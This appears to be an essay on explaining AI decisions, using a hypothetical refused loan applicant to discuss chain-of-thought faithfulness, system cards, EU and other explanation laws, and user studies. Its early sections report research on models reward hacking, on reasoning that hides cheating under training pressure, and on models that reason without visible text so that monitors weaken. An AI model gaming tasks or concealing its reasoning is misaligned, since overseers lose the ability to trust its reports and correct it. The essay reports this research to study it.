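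Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Any short description of such a complicated computation has to leave things out, and one that omits the hint may still describe other things that mattered. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned the hints much more often when allowed more computation at the time of answering. Zaman and Srivastava therefore recommend several kinds of test, including ones that corrupt the written reasoning and check the effect on the answer.

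Leaving something out isn't the same as making something up, but the distinction won't always help the person who gets the explanation. Suppose a loan officer had typed "probably a refusal" at the top of Anna's file, and the model followed that suggestion but wrote only about her missed payments. If the payments also affected the decision, the model's written reasoning might be incomplete rather than false, but it would still omit what Anna would most want to know.

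### Written reasoning as evidence

Written reasoning can still be useful. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, used one language model to monitor another's chain of thought while it worked on programming tasks in training. The monitor looked for *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Models often wrote outright that they meant to cheat. The monitor was very effective, and it did much better than one that could see only the other model's actions and outputs.

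A monitor can work well even when a model's reasoning is unfaithful, because only some of the cheating has to show up in the text. If a model writes that it will fake a test result, that is strong evidence of cheating, but a chain of thought that mentions no cheating is much weaker evidence that none occurred. Anna needs the text to be right about one particular decision, which is a harder standard to meet.

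Barez and colleagues also think chains of thought are useful as communication. They describe, and partly accept, the view that a model's textbook reasoning can help a doctor verify a diagnosis even if the model copied the diagnosis from similar cases in its training data. The doctor is using the text as a justification and can check it against the patient. The danger is that the doctor also takes the text as evidence of how the model works, and then trusts the model with a patient unlike any in the training data.

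### Training models to report on themselves

Developers might train models to give better explanations of themselves, since models do have some information about their own workings. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of simple internal mechanisms that track the limits of Claude 3.5 Haiku's knowledge. But this information doesn't extend to how the model adds, as its incorrect explanation of how it computed 36 + 59 showed.

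General training in reasoning seems to help somewhat. In a 2025 study by Chua and Evans that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned planted hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning. Chen and colleagues got 39% for R1, so these rates depend on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that a related study found that faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning, and so isn't a fixed property of a model.

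Training models to give faithful explanations has had mixed results. Barez and colleagues report that Tanneru and colleagues had partial success by penalising inconsistent explanations, but on complex problems the models often went back to plausible explanations unrelated to what caused their answers.

Training can also make the written reasoning less honest. Google estimated this effect by analysing an existing run in which training put direct pressure on the model's chain of thought. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety documentation. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of it in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model's reasoning left out rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

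Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process couldn't see the reasoning. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training pressure on the written reasoning caused the drop. The affected run was small and wasn't part of any released model. Still, anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating less.

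A penalty unrelated to cheating can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* added a common penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The model still learned to cheat, but its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

Newer models may also need written reasoning less. In September 2026, Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also suggest this, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI estimated that, without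 writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

This weakens one of the better reasons for trusting a chain of thought. If a model can't solve a problem without writing down the steps, those steps must contain much of its reasoning. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing down the steps could probably decide on Anna's loan before writing anything, then write the kind of reasoning that usually accompanies a loan decision.

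### What a system card covers

When a company releases a general-purpose model, it often publishes a *system card*, a long document about the model and the tests it went through. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) covers their training data and process, safety tests, reward hacking, and an assessment of whether the models might pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. It covers safeguards and risks such as help with weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control.

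These documents give a general account of one particular system, so they are more specific than a leaflet on AI. But they mostly describe how the model behaves in tests and how the company handled the risks, rather than how the model reaches its answers. Companies couldn't fully explain that. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic acknowledges that developers don't understand how models do most of the things they do.

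A system card won't explain any single answer either. If Anna's bank used one of these models, the card could help her judge how far to trust the model's account of her refusal, for instance by giving how often its accounts leave out planted hints. But she couldn't learn from it whether the model had left something out in her case. The card also wouldn't contain the bank's instructions to the model, which are part of the system that refused her and may matter more than anything the developer did.

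The bank could find out more by testing the model than by asking it. It could submit Anna's file with and without the missed payments, keeping everything else the same, and run each version many times because a language model's output is partly random. If the model refused her real file in 18 runs out of 20 and the altered one in 3, the missed payments accounted for most of the refusals, regardless of what the model wrote about them.

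## What laws require to be explained

Anna's bank can choose which standard to follow, but it must obey the laws that apply to it. If it operates in the European Union and a program refuses her loan with no human involved, she can demand an explanation. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what that explanation has to contain. Many other legal duties are less demanding, or require giving the information to someone other than the person refused.

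Few of these laws use the word "explainability". They require "meaningful information", "main parameters" or "specific reasons", and a bank or a court has to work out whether the wording calls for explaining a specific result or describing how the system works.

| Law | What it requires | Kind of account | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Articles 13 and 14 | Meaningful information about the logic involved, given in advance | System description | 2018 |
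| GDPR, Article 15 | The same, given on request | Both | 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions that let an organisation interpret a high-risk system's output | System description | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements | Both | Disputable |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Main parameters of a recommender system | System description | 2024 |
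| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Reasons for restricting someone's content | Result explanation | 2024 |
| US credit law | Specific reasons for a refusal | Result explanation | 1970s |
| California's rules on automated decisions | A notice before use, and an answer on request | System description, then both | 2027 |
| Canada's directive for federal departments | How and why the department made a decision | Both, depending on the stakes | 2019 |
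| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Results, main criteria and an overview of training data | Both | January 2026 |

A leaflet on how AI works would satisfy none of them.

### The wording of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with information about people. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

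Other articles set out the duties to inform people. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation collects data from a person or obtains it elsewhere, and Article 15 applies when the person asks. All three require "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. "Logic involved" could mean the general formula or the specific calculation for Anna, as could the bank's "algorithmic process".

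Only recital 71 of the GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of a specific decision. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but don't create rights by themselves, so scholars disputed in 2017 whether the GDPR gave people any such right.

One argument against such a right was that identical words in Articles 13, 14 and 15 must mean identical information, so the general account a bank can give in advance would also be enough after a decision. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, gives several reasons to reject this. A request under Article 15 would be pointless if it only produced the notice Anna had already received. The bank can also explain a decision better once it has made one. And in an earlier case about whether a company has to say who received someone's data, the EU's Court of Justice treated Article 15 as a genuine right of access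 that requires more specific information than the advance notices.

### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the EU settled the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she couldn't be relied on to pay.

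CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from telling her anything more. It had already given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting" in calculating it.

That statement was close to useless because it didn't tell CK how her own details had affected her score. Worse, the information she received showed that her credit standing was very good, and if that was right, the operator had no reason to refuse her.

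In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken Article 15, or had at least failed to give proper reasons for withholding the information. The ruling became final, but the company provided nothing further. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the company had already done enough. CK then sued the council, and the administrative court in Vienna had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet should hand over.

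The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up this minimum:

- The personal data about CK that went into the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- The mathematical formula
- The value that CK received for each factor
- The ranges within which different data get the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. CK could then have checked whether the company had really used the formula in her letter. The Vienna court thought she could not check this with less information, and it asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitled her to make that check.

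The duty fell on the credit agency, even though the phone company had turned CK down, because of an earlier ruling. In December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice had held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. Without that ruling, an agency could say that it only calculated the score, and its client could say that it only followed it.

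### What the court required

The Court of Justice of the EU held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach a specific result. It called this a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism worked and the result it produced.

The words "procedure" and "principles" come from the Czech and Polish versions of the GDPR, whose words for "logic" carry those meanings. The court treated the different language versions as complementing each other. A more substantial argument, based on Article 22, was that people can't usefully contest a decision, or even comment on it, unless they understand the reasons for it, so the information has to be good enough for them to do both.

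The court held that an organisation can't comply merely by sending a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also held that complicated processing doesn't release an organisation from the duty to explain.

A counterfactual explanation may do better. The court said that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently clear to tell CK to what extent different data would have changed the result. Anna, for example, could be told that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment.

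One such sentence might not be enough. The court also required that people be able to understand which of their data the organisation used, and a counterfactual about missed payments doesn't show that income and length of residence also counted. Radtke considers counterfactuals an adequate response to opaque models, but notes that the court was discussing a case in which a possibly incorrect high score had led to a refusal. A cautious bank would list the data it used, tell Anna how each item affected her score, and add one or two counterfactuals.

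A court might accept the bank's one-line formula but not a complex one. The court's objection was that people can't follow complex formulas, and Anna can follow 20 + 24 − 16 + 6. But the formula without her numbers would be a poor reply to her request, because it describes how the system works and leaves her to calculate the result.

The court's English judgment and its press release differ slightly on this point. The judgment requires that the person be able to understand *which* data the organisation used. The press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), adds "and how they have been used". Read alone, the sentence in the judgment might let a bank provide only a list of inputs. But such a list isn't a procedure or a principle, so the press release is the better summary of the whole ruling.

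### Whether the explanation has to be true

The word "actually" may be the most important one in the judgment, because it means the organisation must give a rationale and not just a justification. Although TS 6254 would accept the loan officer's letter about Anna's rent as an explanation, the letter would breach the GDPR as the court reads it. So would a letter in which a language model gives sensible reasons that weren't the actual basis for the decision.

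If Dun & Bradstreet had made a separate profile of CK for the phone company, she was entitled to see it as part of her personal data. If that profile differed from the favourable result she had been shown, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference.

The Court of Justice of the EU was less helpful on how anyone would find out that an explanation was false. The Vienna court had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can check its accuracy. The Court of Justice answered part of this by pointing to another part of Article 15, which lets people see their personal data and check that they are correct. Anna could use that right to discover that the bank had recorded a missed payment twice, but not to check whether the program really took off 8 points for each one. She would probably need the data protection authority for that, since it has the power to obtain all the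 information it needs from the bank.

The expert and the court wanted explanations that serve different purposes. Most phone customers would have struggled to understand the expert's package, but someone with the skill could have used it to detect a false statement by the company. A counterfactual is easy to understand, but the customer can't verify it without access to the model.

Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, doubts that organisations can meet these duties with opaque models. He argues that methods such as SHAP and LIME only approximate what a model does, so their explanations are too unreliable a basis for overturning an unfair decision. He concludes that the law should allow fully automated decisions only with models that people can read, and should ban them for predictions about human conduct, such as whether someone will default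 on a car loan.

The first half of this is Rudin's objection applied to legal rights. It has some force against contribution scores but less against counterfactuals, which can be exactly true of Anna's case even if nobody understands the model. But a counterfactual doesn't give her an account of the procedure and principles. If a court insisted on that part of the ruling, it might be impossible to use some opaque models lawfully for fully automated decisions, though the judgment doesn't go that far.

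### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that the information was a trade secret. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula could easily qualify. Austrian law also provided that, as a rule, people had no right of access if access would reveal a company's business or trade secret.

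The Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR doesn't allow a national law to decide in advance whether trade secrets outweigh the right of access. Recital 63 mentions trade secrets among the limits on that right, but adds that the outcome shouldn't be a refusal to provide any information. The interests therefore have to be weighed in each case.

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data cannot decide for itself what to withhold. It has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides whether the person sees all of it or only part. The list of other customers' scores that the Vienna expert asked for would go through the same process.

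An authority that limits Anna to an explanation of her own result may not protect the bank's formula, because the model is so simple that she could work out every weight from the contributions in a single letter. A counterfactual reveals much less. If Anna learns that 10,000 euros more income would have been enough, she can infer only that the increase is worth at least 6 points. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to prefer counterfactuals, apart from any benefit to the customer.

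### Amendments under negotiation

The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU split off the AI Act amendments and passed them quickly, while the GDPR amendments remained under negotiation.

Two of those amendments matter here, and the first concerns Article 22. In its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, criticises the Commission for no longer framing the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. Governments seem to have disliked the change too. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to leave the article's structure unchanged.

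The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a later draft from June, seems to keep the right not to be subject to automated decisions, but clarifies that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Under this draft, Anna's bank would find it easier to justify letting a program decide, but it would still have to explain those decisions, and there would be more of them.

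The second amendment concerns requests for access. Article 15 only helps people who ask, so rules on refusing requests also limit the right to an explanation. The June draft would let an organisation refuse a request if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the request was excessive. Excessive requests include those made with an abusive intention, such as when a person offers to withdraw the request in return for some benefit. The bank could not refuse Anna's request just because she asked why it had denied her a loan, but it might be able to if she offered to drop the request in exchange for the loan.

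EU governments agreed on a common position on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the position would make unfounded or excessive requests easier to refuse, but the announcement left open how far this goes. The position is not law, so the wording that the court interpreted stays in force for now. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament to have one in February.

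### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems somewhat like products. Most of its requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include programs that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system, from the *deployer*, who uses it. If Anna's bank bought its program from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

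Article 13 sets out what the provider must give the deployer. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with instructions covering its purpose, accuracy and limitations. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The instructions describe the system for a professional reader. Anna has no right to see them, though they may determine whether the bank can answer her.

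Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation from the deployer. If the bank bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision significantly affects Anna in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken".

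The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act partly duplicates the GDPR, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide that right. Radtke thinks *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* leaves Article 86 little scope, since people can already get an explanation of a decision under Article 15 of the GDPR. He thinks Article 86 is mainly useful because it requires an explanation of the AI system's role, for example how several AI systems interacted, which might help someone bring a product liability claim.

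Article 86 probably covers some decisions that the GDPR right does not. The GDPR right applies to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, whereas Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of an AI system's output. Suppose a loan officer at Anna's bank considers the score but makes up her own mind to refuse the loan. Anna may have no claim under the GDPR rules on automated decisions, even though the score influenced the outcome. Article 86 seems to have been written for such cases.

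It is hard to determine when Article 86 applies. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the EU passed *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment, education and access to essential services among the uses covered by the December 2027 date.

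Article 13 is in Chapter III, so the software company has until December 2027 to write its instructions. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which that postponement doesn't mention. On a literal reading, Anna's right to an explanation began in August 2026, more than a year before the software company has to provide the information the bank might need to explain its decision to her.

But the bank could reasonably argue that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and no system is legally high-risk yet. The provision that makes a credit-scoring program high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which the EU did postpone. Until a court or the legislature settles this, Anna would do better to rely on the GDPR if she can.

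### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, puts the two kinds of duty side by side more neatly. It regulates online platforms and other services that store what users post.

Article 27 covers recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or products a user sees. The platform must set out the main parameters in its terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. These parameters are supposed to explain why the system suggests certain information to the user. But the text is the same for everyone, so it doesn't explain a specific result, such as why a user was shown a particular video.

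Article 17 covers restrictions on what people post. If Anna advertises her sofa on a platform and the platform removes the advert as illegal or against its rules, it must give her a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts and circumstances behind the decision, the legal ground or contract term the platform relied on, and how she can appeal. Where relevant, the platform must also disclose whether it used automated means to find the advert or make the decision.

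This is a legal explanation of a specific result. Anna might learn that a program flagged her advert as offering counterfeit goods, and which rule forbids them. The platform doesn't have to say what in the photograph triggered the flag. That may not matter much for an appeal, because she can argue that the sofa is genuine without knowing what triggered the flag.

### Specific reasons in US credit law

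The United States has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before opaque models were common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must either give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons given must be the principal ones. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

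The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so American lenders can't avoid it by adding a loan officer to the process. The reasons must also describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The letter about Anna's rent would therefore be unlawful, as it would be in the EU.

However, the law requires little detail. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, a lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary also states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The applicant isn't entitled to the weights, the passing score or a counterfactual. If Anna applied in the United States, she might receive a letter listing only "missed payments" and "length of residence", and have to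 guess how far she was from approval.

If the lender used a score from a credit reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to tell her the score and the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four.

### California, Canada and South Korea

California's rules on automated decision-making technology require a notice before use and an answer on request. The state's privacy agency adopted them in September 2025, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Before using the technology, a business must tell people what it is for, how it processes their information to reach a decision, and what kinds of information affect the output. People can later ask how the technology processed their own information to generate an output about them, and how the business used that output. The notice describes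 the system, while the answer comes close to what the Court of Justice requires in the EU.

The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid them if a person who understands the output reviews it and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses may also leave trade secrets out of their answers. The European court requires disputed information to go to an authority for balancing, but these rules don't. Loan applicants may benefit little, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers. Rejected job applicants and tenants are more likely to benefit.

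Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal government departments, not private companies. It is an internal instruction from the Treasury Board, which oversees federal administration, rather than a statute. It requires a meaningful explanation of how and why the department made a decision, which would cover both the system and the result. How much explanation a person receives depends on the stakes. Each department fills in a questionnaire that assigns its system to one of four impact levels. At the lowest level, the department can explain common results in a list of questions and answers on its website. At higher levels, it has to explain individual decisions that deny someone a benefit or service. This is a sensible way to save effort, but at the lowest level the website may not explain the result in an unusual case.

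South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before the government imposes fines. Businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for screening loans, must set up measures for explaining the final results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data. Since 2024, the country's data protection law has also let people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions.

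The AI Basic Act requires explanation only as far as it is technically feasible, so a Korean lender with an opaque model could argue that it has told an applicant as much as anyone can work out. That argument would fail in the EU because, under the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an organisation that chooses a complicated model still owes the explanation.

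## What each kind of explanation does for the people who receive it

The court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* assumed that CK could use a good explanation to contest her result. Researchers have studied what people do with explanations, mostly by showing volunteers invented decisions and asking them questions. Anna might want to judge whether the bank's program is fair, get her refusal overturned, do better next time, or decide how much to trust the score, and a letter that helps with one of these may be useless for the others.

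Few of the studies compare a result explanation directly with a system description. Most compare several ways of explaining a result.

### Judging whether a system is fair

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) compared global and local explanations directly. In the study, 160 online workers saw predictions of whether defendants would reoffend and were asked how fair the software was. The two global styles of explanation gave either each input's general influence on the model or reoffending rates for groups, such as people in an age band. The two local styles either compared the defendant with similar past cases or stated which changes to the defendant's details would have changed the prediction.

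Neither kind of explanation was best for everything. Some styles made the software seem less fair in general, while others raised people's confidence in it. Some also seemed better at revealing problems across the whole model, and others at revealing unequal treatment in particular cases. That makes sense, because learning that a defendant would have got a better prediction if he had been white exposes a problem with his case that a general figure for the influence of race would not. But several of the effects were marginal, and people's existing views about algorithms affected their reactions.

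The four styles came from *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), a British study that used them to explain individual decisions. Binns and colleagues gave 325 people 12 invented cases each, such as a refused loan or a frozen bank account. Each person saw only one style, or no explanation. The style made little difference to how fair they thought the process was.

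Another 65 people read about four lenders or insurers that had turned down applicants, each explaining its decision in a different style. This time the style made a difference, and people thought the process less fair when the explanation pointed to a similar past customer, especially compared with one that listed changes that would have helped the applicant.

Anna is more like the 325, since she has one letter from one bank. Rewriting the letter in another style might not change her opinion much. One reason Binns and colleagues suggest is that people have strong views about which facts a program should use, and the case descriptions listed the same facts whatever the style. If they are right, many people could form their opinion from a plain list of inputs.

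Explanations seem to affect perceived fairness when compared with giving no explanation. In an experiment with 267 people, Murray-Rust, Tintarev, Bozzon and colleagues varied the explanation, the human oversight and the chance to contest the decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, and people who felt better informed tended to think the decision fairer overall (*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, 2025).

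These findings concern whether a system *seems* fair, and a bank could make an unfair program seem fair with a well-written letter. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) measured behaviour instead. Lay people in the United States made parole decisions with simulated AI advice, and some saw explanations designed to convey discrimination in denying parole. Those explanations clearly reduced the bias in their decisions. The experiment covered only one kind of unfairness and included no professionals. Its participants were deciding about other people, so it is better evidence about loan officers than about Anna.

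Understanding how a program works may not be enough to judge it. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), which compared text, dialogue and interactive explanations, suggests that people might also need an explanation of how to apply a value such as fairness to an algorithm.

### Contesting a decision

In 2018 a Finnish tribunal ruled on a refusal much like Anna's. *What to explain when explaining is difficult?* (Asghari, Birner and colleagues, 2021) describes how the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned down a man with no bad credit record, then told him it had no obligation to justify the decision. An investigation found that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, lived in a town, or spoken Swedish as his mother tongue. His income and his own credit rating played no part. The tribunal banned the practice as discrimination and threatened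 a fine of 100,000 euros if it continued.

Asghari and colleagues think a refused applicant gains nothing from learning more about how the system works in general, because the legal question is whether this particular decision was wrong. They think the whole model is a concern for advocacy groups. Their own example doesn't quite support this, because a list of the program's inputs would have shown the man in it that the program used his sex and language but not his income, which is most of what he needed to know.

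Which kind of explanation helps more probably depends on where the mistake is. If the rule itself is unlawful, a description of the rule can reveal that. If the rule is fine but the bank has recorded Anna's missed payment twice, she needs an explanation of her own case.

Philosophers and computer scientists have recently questioned whether the usual explanations of results help either. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactuals and LIME are of limited value for contesting decisions. A counterfactual describes what would have to be different for Anna to get another decision, but to appeal, she has to show that the bank should have decided differently on the actual facts. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that if a loan officer makes the final decision, Anna also needs to understand how the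 officer used the program's recommendation. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) argues that people also need to know why an organisation built and introduced the system.

Beyond these arguments, evidence from people who have tried to contest real decisions suggests a more basic difficulty, which is that an explanation alone may not be enough. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024) is an interview study of people seeking public services in India and the United States. According to *Contestability on the Margins*, a summary from Harvard's CRCS research centre, they needed an explanation of why they had been denied, but some were afraid to complain and others had no access to legal knowledge. The man in Finland got his explanation only after an official had taken up his case.

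None of this work measures whether people win more appeals with one kind of explanation than with another, which would be the most useful thing to know.

### Changing a future result

*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) summarises studies in which people generally found counterfactuals easier to act on than lists of important inputs, especially after a refusal. In 19 earlier laboratory interviews, which Binns and colleagues held before their online experiments, one participant approved of a counterfactual telling a refused applicant that 2,000 pounds more income would have been enough. Another participant, told what share of women had had their accounts frozen, objected that the figure "gives you nothing".

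According to the same summary, a counterfactual may be worse than such a list when it doesn't fit the person's needs. Suppose Anna is about to move, and the bank tells her that three more years at her address would have been enough. A list headed by missed payments would at least have given her something she could use.

Programs that search for counterfactuals usually look for the smallest change, but people may not choose that way. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) compared measures of the size of a change with the preferences of 20 online workers, then ran a two-day study in which 41 people chose between changes in realistic credit applications. It proposes that people choose in two stages, based on whether a change is acceptable and how far away it is, weighted by what matters to them. The bank would have to ask Anna what she is willing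 to do, which it can't do in a standard letter.

Contribution scores can send people in the wrong direction. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a fictional applicant, Alex, who had scored 31 on an application for a higher credit card limit. Participants saw three result explanations, one at a time:

- Contribution scores, produced with SHAP
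- A counterfactual
- Curves showing how Alex's score would change if one input varied and the others stayed the same

After each explanation, the researchers asked which inputs had mattered most, whether a given input had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation could answer all four questions, but participants rarely noticed. Four of the nine used the contribution scores to work out what would happen if an input increased. One reasoned that because three inputs had contributed negatively, their values must be low and Alex should increase them.

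If Anna applied that rule to her contributions (−3 for income, −12 for missed payments and −4 for years at her address), she would conclude that she should miss more payments. She would see that this is wrong, but she might not notice the same mistake with an input whose effect is less obvious.

Seven participants made the opposite, more common mistake of assuming that the inputs in the counterfactual had mattered most. If Anna's letter mentioned only the 10,000 euros, she might think income was the main reason for her refusal, although it accounts for 3 of her 19 points when she is compared with the average applicant.

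### Deciding how far to rely on an output

The best evidence for system descriptions comes from situations where someone, unlike Anna, has to decide whether to follow the program's score, as a loan officer does, though the studies conflict. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that adding a global explanation to a local one helped people understand the model in some studies, and in one of them kept people from trusting it too much. In others, it added work without improving how well people did the task.

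The survey's explanation for the conflict is plausible. Global explanations tended to help when a prediction came from figures, as with the risk of reoffending, because people can't tell from the figures alone how they lead to the prediction. They didn't help when the material was text, because readers could check the explanation against the text themselves. Loan scoring uses figures, so the officer might benefit from having both the formula and the account of Anna's case.

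People given both kinds of explanation seem to use both. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports a study in which participants saw local and global images of how certain a model was. They trusted the more certain model more, as they should have, and based their choices on the two kinds of image about equally. The study also provides the best argument for the leaflet, because most participants without a background in AI didn't know how an AI system learns at all, and so weren't comfortable with the explanations or the figures. General information about AI might have prepared them for the other two kinds of explanation, although the study didn't test that.

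Small changes in wording can matter too. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of four conditions and compared two forms of counterfactual. A point counterfactual gives a single value, such as an income of 50,000 euros, while an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as any income from 50,000 euros up. Only the interval form did significantly better than no explanation on both understanding of the model and the trust people demonstrated, though more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. A range contains a little more information about how the system behaves, so it is slightly closer to a system description.

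Other results are less encouraging. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on a financial advice program, where SHAP explanations neither improved people's understanding nor helped them trust the program to the right degree. It also cites two experiments on interactive explanations: one, about student admissions, found that interaction improved lay people's comprehension, while the other, about car insurance, found the reverse.

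*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies, which often gave inconsistent results on trust, understanding and task performance. There are probably studies that support the claim that a given kind of explanation builds trust, and others that support the opposite claim.

### How explanations mislead

After the interviews, Xuan and colleagues tested 316 people online to measure how often they read too much into an explanation. Some saw contribution scores and the others saw curves. A third of each group had only the explanation. Another third could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation couldn't answer their question. The rest had a chatbot that also supplied an explanation that could answer it. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the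 ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Share of unanswerable questions that people recognised | Contribution scores | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplies a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

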